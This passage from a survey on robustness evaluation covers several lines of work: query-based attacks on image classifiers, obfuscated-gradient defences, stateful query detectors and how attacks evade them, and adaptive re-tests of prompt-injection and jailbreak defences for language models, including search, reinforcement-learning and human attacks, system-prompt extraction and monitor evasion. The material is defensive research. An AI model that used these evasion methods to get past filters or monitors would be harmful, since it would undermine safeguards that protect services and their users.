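One experiment in the survey compares three targeted attacks, each with up to 100,000 queries. The attack by Ilyas and colleagues and Suya and colleagues' adaptation of the Square Attack both used the top label and its score, while SignFlip used only the label. As the number of queries grew, the adapted Square Attack clearly beat the older score-based attack and reached a success rate of over 30%, but it did worse than SignFlip for most of the query budget.

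The top score is awkward to use in a targeted attack because the target label probably isn't on top for the original image, so the attacker can't see its score. The attacker has to start from a picture of the target class and move toward the original while keeping the target label in first place. SignFlip also works this way, but it ignores the score. The Square Attack was designed to start from the original image, so Suya and colleagues had to rebuild it. They first borrowed a fixed rule from an older attack for deciding when to move closer, but this made the Square Attack even less effective, so they replaced it with a rule that adjusts itself after repeated failures.

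An attacker who sees the score can ignore it and run SignFlip, so the result shows only that researchers had not yet learned to use the score well. A company that tested its service with only the two score-based attacks would have overestimated its robustness, and one that saw the full comparison might have wrongly concluded that publishing the score was harmless. To estimate robustness for a given channel, a tester has to include the best attacks from every channel that reveals less.

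The ranking of attacks also depends on whether queries or running time is limited. Suya and colleagues compared two label-only attacks in the untargeted setting. One used statistical modelling to choose each query and succeeded more often when queries were few. The other, RayS, did much less computing per query and succeeded more often in the same running time. A robustness figure from either attack alone would describe the classifier's resistance to one kind of attacker.

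### Defences with useless gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* showed in 2018 that defences that withstood gradient attacks were often still vulnerable. They had seemed safe against all other attacks because gradients give an attacker more feedback than scores or labels do. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences' designers claimed robustness to white-box attackers but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences had gradients that gave the attacker no useful direction. The team broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

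The gradients failed for different reasons. Some defences included a step with no usable gradient, some behaved randomly, and some passed the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient became too small or too large to use. The adversarial examples still existed, but the standard method could not find them.

Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for a brighter point. The encoding changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to label adversarial examples correctly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, they reported 80% accuracy under their own white-box attack, which had full access to the model. Accuracy fell further, to 67%, on images that had fooled a different model, although this attack used no access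 to the target.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran the defended classifier as designed but calculated the slopes as if the encoding's jumps were smooth ramps. Accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding achieved about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the classifier less robust, because the designers had trained it against their own weak attack and left it vulnerable to a stronger one.

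The team listed five signs of useless gradients:

- an attack that takes one step beats an attack that takes many;
- black-box attacks beat white-box attacks;
- attacks fail even with no limit on the size of the change;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger limit does not increase success.

They warned that the list might not catch every case, but researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass the test even when its apparent robustness comes from useless gradients.

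According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences that their designers tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team then re-tested thirteen recent defences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and got around all of them. The table gives some results from both re-tests. Conditions differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

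| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy after the re-test | What the new attack did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (2018) | 80% | 30% | Replaced jumps with ramps when calculating slopes |
| Random resizing and padding (2018) | 32.8% | 0% | Averaged over the random choices |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 50.0% | 0.16% | Averaged over 20,000 nearby images at each step |
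| Error-correcting codes (2019) | 57% | Under 5% | Removed a numerically unstable calculation and repeated the attack |
| Diverse ensemble (2019) | 48.4% | 0% | Took larger and more steps, then added a different attack |
| ME-Net (2019) | 50% | 32% | Averaged over 40 random versions at each step |
| Mixup inference (2020) | About 57% | 43.9% | Included the defence's mixing step in the attack |

In every row, the attacker had full access to the model in both evaluations, so the drops come from better use of the same information and more computing, not from a richer feedback channel. The drop can be roughly broken down for the diverse ensemble, a group of networks trained to disagree with one another. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running the attack for 50 steps instead of the original 10 lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Three repetitions from random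 starting points lowered it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a heavily distorted image and follows the decision boundary toward the original image, lowered it to 5%, and repeating that attack lowered it to zero.

### Scores and labels as a check on gradients

A defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker without changing the labels, so attacks that ignore gradients are a natural check. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, a designer rounds the scores of an undefended network very finely. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere and a naive gradient attack fails, but an attacker can still compare the scores of two slightly different images to see which is closer to fooling the network.

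k-Winners-Take-All was a deliberate version of this idea. It keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which signals survive, so the scores jump about and the slope at any one point says little about what lies a short distance away. Its designers tested it with gradient attacks and with transfer attacks, which they considered the strongest black-box test. They didn't try attacks that query the defended model for scores or labels, and Tramèr and colleagues regard this as the biggest gap in the evaluation. Even label-only attacks, they say, can match gradient attacks if they run for long enough.

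Measuring the slope over a wider neighbourhood was enough to defeat the defence, but it took 20,000 samples for each of 100 steps, or 2 million per image. A real attacker who had to pay for every query might well give up before then. The re-test shows that the designers' claim of white-box robustness was false, but not that a service with a strict query limit would be as easy to defeat.

Random defences can make score-based and label-only attacks fail without being robust. ME-Net deletes a random selection of pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its designers reported that it resisted one attack of each kind. Those attacks do poorly against any random defence, because the same image can get different replies and a binary search can then discard the wrong half of its interval. Their failure was therefore weak evidence that ME-Net was robust, and averaging over the randomness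 revealed its vulnerability. A tester needs attacks that fail for different reasons, so that one trick is unlikely to stop them all.

### Benchmarks and attacks in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers started in 2020, follows this principle. Its standard test combines three gradient attacks with the Square Attack and counts an image as safe only if all four fail. The test catches many cases of useless gradients, but its set of attacks is fixed. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen cases that no single strategy would have broken every defence and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

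Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that claim in *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark in which AI agents try to break defences as a researcher would. They counted more than thirty published defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective, and search without gradients is often enough to break one. They collected 51 working implementations of real defences and 24 simplified versions written for teaching. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simplified defences but only 13% of the real ones. The best agent on the real defences broke 21%.

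The agents had the paper and the code for each defence, and even giving them a published attack on the same defence did not significantly improve their results. They lacked the skill to turn this information into a working attack. These results date from March 2025, and models have since become far better at long programming tasks, so 21% is a poor guide to what an automated attacker could do at the end of 2026.

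Research also continues on attacks that use less feedback than gradients provide. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) presents a label-only attack intended to be more efficient, and *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses an image-generating model to attack classifiers that return scores. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defense that makes the scores less useful to attackers.

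*How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) notes that routine image processing outside the laboratory, such as compression, can greatly weaken adversarial examples, and that transfer attacks are less effective than attacks that query the target. The two points are related. If a service compresses every upload, its replies already reflect the compression, so an attacker who can query it will discard changes that don't survive. An attacker who relies on a surrogate model has to predict what the service will do to the image.

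## Defences that detect or mislead repeated queries

An attacker who searches for an adversarial example by querying a classifier usually sends it hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. Few honest users do this, so a service that stores past queries can look for sets of similar pictures instead of judging each picture separately.

### How a service recognises a search

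Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed the first detector of this kind for adversarial examples in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). It keeps a record of each user's queries. A neural network converts every image into a list of 256 numbers, and similar images get similar lists, even if one is a rotated or brightened copy of the other. For each new image, the detector averages the distances to the 50 closest images in the record. If the average falls below a threshold, the service closes the account. The team set the threshold to flag 0.1% of the ordinary images in the classifier's training set.

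Two existing label-only attacks still found an adversarial example every time, but they used up many accounts. One took 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, and the other took 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both were detected once every 51 queries, which is the fastest rate the defence allows because it needs 50 earlier images for comparison. The best method tested for disguising the queries succeeded 76% of the time and used 97 accounts per success.

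Closing accounts only helps if new ones are expensive. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assume that attackers can get as many as they want. Their detector compares each query with those of all users, and it refuses the query instead of closing the account:

1. Round the image's brightness values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Lay the values out in a row and hash every run of 20 (or 50 for large images), mixing in a secret salt.
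3. Keep 50 of the hashes, chosen by a fixed rule, as the image's fingerprint.
4. Refuse the query if more than 25 of its hashes match those of a stored fingerprint.

The fingerprint covers the image in small pieces, so changing one part of the image leaves most of the fingerprint intact, whereas any change to a password produces an unrelated hash. A small image of 3,072 values has 3,053 overlapping runs of 20 consecutive values, and changing one value affects at most 20 of those runs.

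In tests on four image collections, Blacklight detected four of the five attacks after an average of 2 to 7 queries, and the slowest-moving one after 19 to 48. None of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. Against the 2019 detector, the same attacks succeeded 78% to 100% of the time if the attacker kept opening new accounts. Blacklight clears its store about once a day, so an attacker could wait for the next reset after every refusal, but the fastest attack would then take about three years.

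At the default setting, Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of test images. At a rate of 0.1%, a service with a million queries a day would wrongly refuse 1,000 of them. The rate would be much higher for some honest users, such as those with a fixed camera that submits a nearly identical frame every second, all day. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive mathematical limits on how well such detectors can catch attacks while keeping false alarms low.

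### What a refusal tells the attacker

A refusal withholds the label but reveals that the query was too similar to an earlier one. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) used this one-bit feedback to adapt six existing attacks to four detectors, including Blacklight and the 2019 design. The attacker did not know which detector was in place, or whether there was one. The table gives success rates against Blacklight on small images.

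| Attack | What it sees | Unadjusted | Retries after refusals | Also learns from refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Square | Scores | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| QEBA | Labels | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| SurFree | Labels | 0% | 79% | 81% |
| Boundary | Labels | 0% | 7% | 98% |

The unadjusted attacks stopped at their first refusal, so they also made fewer attempts. The last two columns are a better test of the effect of feedback, because both kinds of attacker could continue after a refusal and had the same limit of 100,000 queries. For five of the six attacks, nearly all the gain came from learning how different two queries had to be to avoid a refusal. SurFree's gain came mostly from being able to continue after a refusal.

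Blacklight made the attacks more expensive, but not by much. The NES attack took about 900 queries on an undefended classifier and 1,540 on one protected by Blacklight. Feng and colleagues estimated the extra cost at under $1 to about $18 per adversarial example at commercial prices. Making Blacklight stricter raised its false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

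The 2019 detector also became easier to defeat because newer attacks needed fewer queries. A newer targeted label-only attack used 19 accounts, compared with 97 for the best one in the original tests, although the two teams measured the size of the change to the input differently. Some untargeted attacks needed only two or three accounts.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) presents a newer detector and reports that the 2023 method evades it only by adding so much noise that the image is no longer a useful adversarial example. This is better evidence than a test with unadjusted attacks, because the 2023 method adapts to each detector. An attack built specifically for the new design could still do better.

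Detection is harder for language models, because an attacker can split a harmful task into requests that look neither harmful nor alike. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) considers defences that review a user's past queries, and notes that attackers may switch accounts to avoid them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for patterns across accounts. Its monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with related requests from other users. Once a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the requests together.

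In simulated traffic, this defence caught distributed cyberattacks about 30% earlier than a monitor that judged each conversation alone. It added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of a prompt across several accounts. Its advantage shrank as the volume of harmless traffic grew. *TwinGate* (2026) addresses the same problem for services that cannot tell users apart. The UK AI Security Institute has also advised developers to monitor traffic in batches.

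### When a flagged query costs more

A simple query count treats every reply as equally expensive. On a social network that filters out nudity, an accepted upload costs an attacker almost nothing, while a rejected one may lead to a suspension. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore define the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

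where $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number that the filter rejects, $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the penalty for a rejection. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimate that $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is 1,000 to 10,000 times $c_0$.

In the attacks examined, the filter flagged at least half of the queries. Suppose an attacker wants to find the point between two images where the label changes, to within one part in 10,000. Repeatedly halving the interval takes about 13 queries, and the filter flags six or seven of them. Approaching from the permitted side in small steps yields the same 13 bits of information with only one flag, on the last query, but takes about 5,000 queries on average.

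The team redesigned several label-only attacks along these lines. The table gives the median number of queries needed to bring the change to an ImageNet picture down to a set size.

| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| OPT, redesigned | About 1.7 million | 686 |

OPT is the worst of the four original attacks on both counts, but its redesigned version draws fewer flags than any of them. Under the cost formula, the redesigned attack is better than HopSkipJump only if the penalty for a flag is more than about 6,000 times that for an ordinary query. It would also have to send over a million similar pictures, and detectors like Blacklight look for such similarity.

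A redesign of a different attack, RayS, was more practical. A commercial nudity filter flagged 172 of the 225 queries that the original attack needed, and 79 of the 311 that the redesigned version needed. Facebook restricts an account after seven violations. Debenedetti and colleagues calculate that under a similar rule, the original attack would use about 25 accounts and the redesigned one about 12.

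*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) reports further improvements of up to 40% in some settings, but *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are still enough to alert a defender. A robustness test that ignores the penalties for flagged queries can therefore make a monitored service look weaker than it is.

### Noisy, rounded and false replies

A service can also answer every query but make the answers less useful. Suppose that it adds fresh random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each score. An attacker who sends the same image $n$ times and averages the replies reduces the error to

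$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Ten times as much noise takes 100 times as many queries to average out, but the attacker can still recover the information. The service could prevent this by always adding the same noise to the same image, though the attacker could then average over slightly different images. Small amounts of noise rarely affect honest users, but noise strong enough to change the label gives them wrong answers.

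Rounding removes information because many small changes to an image no longer affect the score the attacker sees. But the attacker still sees the label, so rounding can at most reduce the feedback to labels alone. With only labels, the attacks by Ilyas and colleagues needed far more queries, but few of them failed. Rounding doesn't affect honest users who need only the label, but it gives less precise scores to those who use them to decide which cases to check by hand.

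A detector could answer suspicious queries with random labels instead of refusing them, which would hide that it had detected them. Feng and colleagues expect attackers to recognise random replies from their distribution. They also point out that someone who sends an unaltered image twice could get a wrong label. An attacker would then succeed without altering the image, and an honest user would get a wrong answer. Li and colleagues considered misleading replies for Blacklight but chose refusals, partly because misleading replies need more computing and record-keeping.

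Researchers have since tried false replies on language models, where an automated attacker uses another model to judge whether each answer is harmful. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents ProAct, which exploits that judge's mistakes. When the protected model refuses a request, a second model writes a harmless reply that looks like a successful jailbreak, and a third checks whether it is convincing. The attacker's judge labels this reply a success, and the attack stops.

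ProAct reduced the success rate of X-Teaming, an attack that develops over several turns of conversation, from 77% to 13% on GPT-4.1-mini in one set of tests, but only from 79% to 69% on Llama 3 8B in another. The tests used published attacks with their usual settings. An attacker who expects decoys can keep going after an apparent success and check the answers more carefully. If the check is reliable, a decoy is no more useful to the defender than a refusal, but if the attacker has no way to check, the decoy removes information because even a real success becomes doubtful. The unrestricted decoys fooled a small judging model 99% of the time and GPT-5 89% of the time.

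Zhao and colleagues found no loss of quality on an instruction-following benchmark, but such tasks give a model little reason to refuse. Honest users are at risk when the model would wrongly refuse their requests. A nurse who asks about a dangerous dose might receive a convincing but meaningless answer, which is worse than a refusal if she acts on it.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HoneyTrap*, use vague and delaying replies to keep attackers occupied over a long conversation. They report an average reduction in attack success of 68.77% compared with other defences, on models that are now old, and say that the system also held up against an attacker who adapted to it. These delays mainly make each attempt take more time and effort. An alternative is to send the same refusal every time, which gives the attacker less to learn from without misleading anyone.

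### Obscurity and attempt limits

All these defences can be criticised as security through obscurity, because they protect a weak system by hiding something about it. The model behind the detector is as easy to fool as before. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their defence fails if an attacker learns the classifier's internal numbers, and it can't detect a transfer attack that sends no exploratory queries. They also keep their similarity network secret. By their calculation, an attacker who watches when accounts close could learn roughly 5.6 bits about that network from each account. Delaying the closures can reduce this to 4.4 bits, but may let the attacker send twice as many queries from each account.

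Login pages also depend on limiting attempts, and few people would call that security through obscurity. NIST publishes its limit, which still works against attackers who have read it. This fits Kerckhoffs' principle, as does Blacklight, which keeps only its salt secret and can replace it daily. Brown and colleagues gave testers full access to their monitor for two months and used the results to improve it.

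Decoys can also work against an attacker who knows they are in use. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes honeywords, false passwords that a site plants in its password file so that anyone who uses one reveals the theft. A thief may know that the file contains honeywords without knowing which they are. Other decoys depend on the attacker not knowing how to recognise them. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an AI attacker recognised decoy computer systems 97% of the time with a list of clues and 19% of the time without one.

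Query limits on an image classifier differ from attempt limits on passwords in two ways. An attempt limit on a random code fixes the chance of success regardless of the attacker's skill, because a wrong guess gives almost no information about the right one. A query limit on a classifier does not fix that chance, since each reply helps the attacker choose the next query and better attacks need fewer replies. Password limits also apply to the victim's account, which an attacker cannot duplicate, whereas the 2019 detector limits the attacker's own accounts.

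Blacklight is closer to a limit on password attempts because it restricts queries about the same image, whoever sends them. But it needs a rule to decide which images count as the same. In attacks by Feng and colleagues, the refusals revealed enough about that rule to get around it. These attacks succeeded without knowledge of the salt, Blacklight's only secret.

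## Twelve language-model defences re-tested with adaptive attacks

Designers of language-model defences have often repeated the mistake that the 2018 and 2020 re-tests exposed in image classifiers. They tested a new defence against a fixed list of known jailbreaks or prompt injections, or ran a standard automated attack without adapting it to the defence. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve of these defences with stronger attacks. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Nasr and colleagues presented the work at USENIX Security in 2026.

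### The defences and the attackers

Three of the defences add text to the model's prompt. Spotlighting marks parts of the text so that the model can tell the user's instructions from outside material. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material. RPO adds a passage, found by automated optimisation, that discourages harmful answers. Another three, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters that use a separate classifier to look for attacks.

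Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the detector doesn't return the key, it has probably followed an instruction in the text. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for it probably came from the outside material.

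Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: white-box, black-box with scores (such as the probability of each possible next word), and black-box with only the finished text. They used four kinds of attack.

- **Gradients.** This attack needs white-box access. The team considers it unreliable for text and used it only on RPO.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model writes an attempt, sees the reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. It goes through 32 such sessions per test case, and training adjusts it toward whatever scored well. The scores used word probabilities from the target. The attacking model also received the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence.
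- **Search.** A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrites earlier attempts after reading the target's replies and a critic model's marks out of ten. It has up to 800 queries. Against the filters, it also saw the filter's verdict and confidence.
- **People.** More than 500 contestants competed for $20,000 in prizes. They watched the agent's reasoning and actions live and learned whether each attempt had worked, but nobody told them which defences were in place.

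The table shows the automated results. Eight of the defences were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant with tools such as email and a calendar comes across planted instructions. Their static figures come from a single attack template included with the benchmark. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model. A dash marks a defence tested on a different benchmark.

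| Defence | Static success | Adaptive success | Attack | What the attacker saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | Search | Text |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | Search | Text |
| RPO | – | 98%; 96% | Reinforcement learning; gradients | Scores; model internals |
| Circuit Breakers | – | 100% | Reinforcement learning | Scores |
| StruQ | – | 100% | Reinforcement learning | Scores |
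| Meta-SecAlign | 5% | 96% | Search | Text |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | Search | Text and filter's confidence |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | Search | Text and filter's confidence |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | Search | Text and filter's confidence |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | Search | Text and filter's confidence |
| Data Sentinel | Near 0% (designers' figure) | Bypassed in every case | Reinforcement learning | Scores |
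| MELON | 0% | 89% | Search | Text |

The paper reports that attack success against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching rose from "as low as 1%" with static attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. The lowest static rates above zero, 1% for Spotlighting and 4% for Prompt Sandwiching, were measured with these defences added to Meta-SecAlign, and search then succeeded 99% of the time against both. Meta-SecAlign alone had a static rate of only 5%, and *Meta SecAlign* (2025) reports 1.9%. Most of the apparent robustness therefore came from the model's training rather than the two prompting defences.

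On GPT-5 Mini, the template never worked, with or without a defence, so every configuration would have got a perfect score on a static test. But search succeeded in between 47% and 81% of cases.

### Why the team did not limit computing power

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all, not how hard it was to break. They therefore assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, as security researchers normally do, so that the result would reflect the defence's strength and not the attacker's resources. They accept that a system can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, but in their view a defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in 24 hours does not have that kind of security.

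This makes the re-test good evidence against a claim that a defence is robust to any realistic attacker, but much less informative about what a particular attacker could do with 20 attempts and no view of the agent's replies. How much weight to give such attackers is disputed, though Nasr and colleagues themselves say that filters can still be useful against unsophisticated attacks. In *New prompt injection papers*, the programmer Simon Willison (simonw, 2025) was more critical. He called static examples "an almost useless way to evaluate these defenses" and doubted that reliable defences would arrive soon.

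Two members of the re-test team had worked on defences that the team attacked. Chawin Sitawarin is a co-author of StruQ, and Sander Schulhoff wrote the description of Prompt Sandwiching that the paper cites. The other designers do not appear to have published a direct reply.

### What the jump measures

The search attack makes more attempts than the static template, receives feedback from the target, uses a strong language model to write each attempt and, in some cases, has a description of the defence. A rise from 28% to 99% is the combined effect of these differences.

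Much of the rise in attack success also occurs without a defence. Against an undefended agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the template succeeded on 30% of cases and search on all of them, with a median of 13 queries per success. With Spotlighting, search still succeeded on 99% of cases, with a median of 14 queries. PIGuard lowered search's success to 71% and raised the median to 46 queries, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without PIGuard. Comparing defended and undefended systems under the same attack is a better measure of a defence's value than comparing a weak attack with a strong one.

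For MELON, the team also varied how much the attacker knew about the defence's design. On an agent using Llama 3.3 70B, the static template succeeded in 23% of cases, search without knowledge of MELON in 76%, and search with full knowledge of MELON in 95%. Knowing the design added 19 percentage points. The 53-point difference between the static template and search without that knowledge came from some mixture of feedback, extra attempts and better-written attacks.

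Extra attempts could explain much of this. The medians were only 13 or 14 queries, so an attacker who asked the same language model for 14 different injections, without reading any replies, might have done nearly as well. Nasr and colleagues do not report testing this.

The reinforcement-learning attack on Data Sentinel is better evidence that feedback mattered. The attacking model's first attempts all scored badly, but it then found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into a reliable attack. Without scores, it would have had trouble telling a partial success from a complete failure. However, the score included how likely the detector was to repeat its secret key, which an outside attacker would not normally see.

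Against RPO, the gradient attack had access to the model's internals but did slightly worse than reinforcement learning, which had less detailed access. As in the image experiments, the result depends on the attack method as well as the information available to the attacker.

### What the human contest adds

On 29 combinations of defence, model and task that both people and the search attack attempted, at least one contestant succeeded on every combination, while search succeeded on 69%. The human success rate of 100% combines all contestants' attempts. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than search. A fair comparison would also give search many independent runs, since its results vary a lot from run to run.

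A crowd of attackers can also break a defence that stops almost every individual attempt. In one contest task on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded with the MELON defence. At that rate, 500 independent submissions would have about an 87% chance of including at least one success.

These rates per submission are a poor way to rank defences. In another task on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The filter is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack, but the rates also depend on the contestants, who varied in skill, chose how much effort to put into each task, and could resubmit a prompt that had already worked.

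The contestants didn't know the defence but could watch the agent's reasoning, whereas the attacking model in the reinforcement-learning runs had a description of the defence and a numerical score. The difference between their results therefore can't be attributed to human ingenuity alone.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

To isolate the effect of feedback, a tester could run the search attack twice with the same attacking model, the same description of the defence and the same 800 attempts, but withhold the target's replies in one run. A stricter control would replace those replies with ones from an unrelated case, so that the attacker had as much text to read but nothing useful to learn from it. Further runs could reveal only a yes or no, or only the filter's confidence. Nasr and colleagues gave their search text feedback because they expected it to do little better than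 random guessing with only a yes or no. That expectation may be too pessimistic, since the AutoDojo attack had some success against PIGuard with one-bit feedback.

The other causes need their own comparisons:

- **Attempts:** record the success rate of the blind attack after 1, 10, 100 and 800 tries.
- **Knowledge of the design:** repeat the MELON comparison on the other defences.
- **Computing power:** keep the number of queries fixed and change the attacking model, or run the reinforcement-learning sessions without the training between them.
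- **Human ingenuity:** give people and the automated attack the same information and the same number of tries, and hide the agent's reasoning from half of the people.

Testers would also have to try these changes together, because one may matter only when another is present. For example, a description of the defence may be more useful to an attacker who can check whether an idea worked. Some studies of prompt injection come closer to these controls. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, keeps the scenarios, attackers and defenders fixed while varying how many rounds of attack are counted.

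The results of adaptive testing also depend on which attack is used. A study by He and colleagues tested several of the same defences on a small open model with six attacks. The most successful of the six had a success rate of 52.5% against Spotlighting, 27.5% against sandwiching and 30% against MELON, far below the figures in the re-test. The models and test cases also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the attacks alone. Still, testers who report that a defence withstood "adaptive attacks" need to say which ones.

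### Token probabilities and fitted prompts

An earlier study, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024), partly separates the effect of search from that of a well-chosen prompt. Its attack used the probabilities that some models returned for each token (a word or piece of a word). It made random changes to part of a prompt and kept those that made a compliant opening to the reply more likely. The attacker could therefore detect a slight rise in the probability of compliance even when the model still refused and the text of its reply was unchanged.

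The table gives success rates on 50 harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4. R2D2 is a model trained to resist an earlier automated jailbreak.

| Model | Standard prompt | Prompt fitted to the model | Best prompt plus search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | – | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 72% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 8% | 90% | 100% |

Search accounted for nearly all of the gain on Llama 3 8B, while most of the gain on R2D2 came from a prompt structured differently from the attacks used in its training. On GPT-4o, the fitted prompt added 72 points and search added the last 28. Search took up to 10,000 steps per run, so its contribution reflects extra attempts as well as feedback. For GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, the search also started from text that had worked on an easier request.

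Andriushchenko and colleagues had used feedback from GPT-3.5 Turbo to refine the standard prompt rule by rule, and it succeeded on every request to that model. A static attack can therefore reflect what its author learned from another target, so its success rate doesn't purely measure what an attacker can do without feedback.

Withholding probabilities gave uneven protection. Anthropic did not provide them, so the team developed attacks on GPT-4 and transferred them to Claude models. These attacks succeeded on every request to Claude 3 Sonnet but on none to Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's interface also let users write the beginning of the model's reply, and attacks that used this feature succeeded on every request to both models without any search. The results show how an interface can help an attacker, but these models are now old, so the results do not show how easy current models are to jailbreak.

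### Fitting an attack to eight defences

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on two agents built on small open models. The defences included perplexity filtering, which blocks text that a language model scores as improbable, and paraphrasing, which rewrites outside material before the agent reads it. The researchers had white-box access to the agents and the defences, and their attacks succeeded in more than half of 100 cases in every test. They also compared attacks fitted to a defence with gradient attacks developed against the undefended agent.

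| Defence | Agent | Attack not fitted to the defence | Attack fitted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filtering | Vicuna 7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filtering | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna 7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

Both attackers could use the agent's gradients, so the increases of 26 to 52 points come mainly from fitting the attack to the defence. But they do not isolate the effect of knowing the defence, because the fitted attacks used different algorithms and the one against paraphrasing also had an extra stage of optimisation. Zhan and colleagues did not test combinations of defences or measure how much each defence interfered with ordinary tasks.

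### Checks outside the model

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested nine configurations, including one with no defence, over much longer attacks. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. The researchers put three secrets in a model's hidden instructions and gave an automated attacker up to 500 rounds of ten attempts to extract them. The attacker saw the model's replies, scored them by how much they leaked, and built on the best attempts.

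Only the two configurations with an output filter leaked nothing. The filter is ordinary application code that blocks a reply if it contains pieces of the hidden instructions, so an attacker's prompts cannot disable it. Deep and colleagues report 15,000 attacks without a leak, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000.

The other single defences failed after 39 to 277 rounds, or roughly 390 to 2,770 attempts. In each case, the scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to almost complete disclosure in one round. A 25-round test would have missed all of these breakthroughs. The long flat period suggests that the replies gave the attacker little guidance until it found a promising approach. However, the study didn't include a blind attacker making the same number of attempts, so it can't show how much feedback sped up the breakthroughs.

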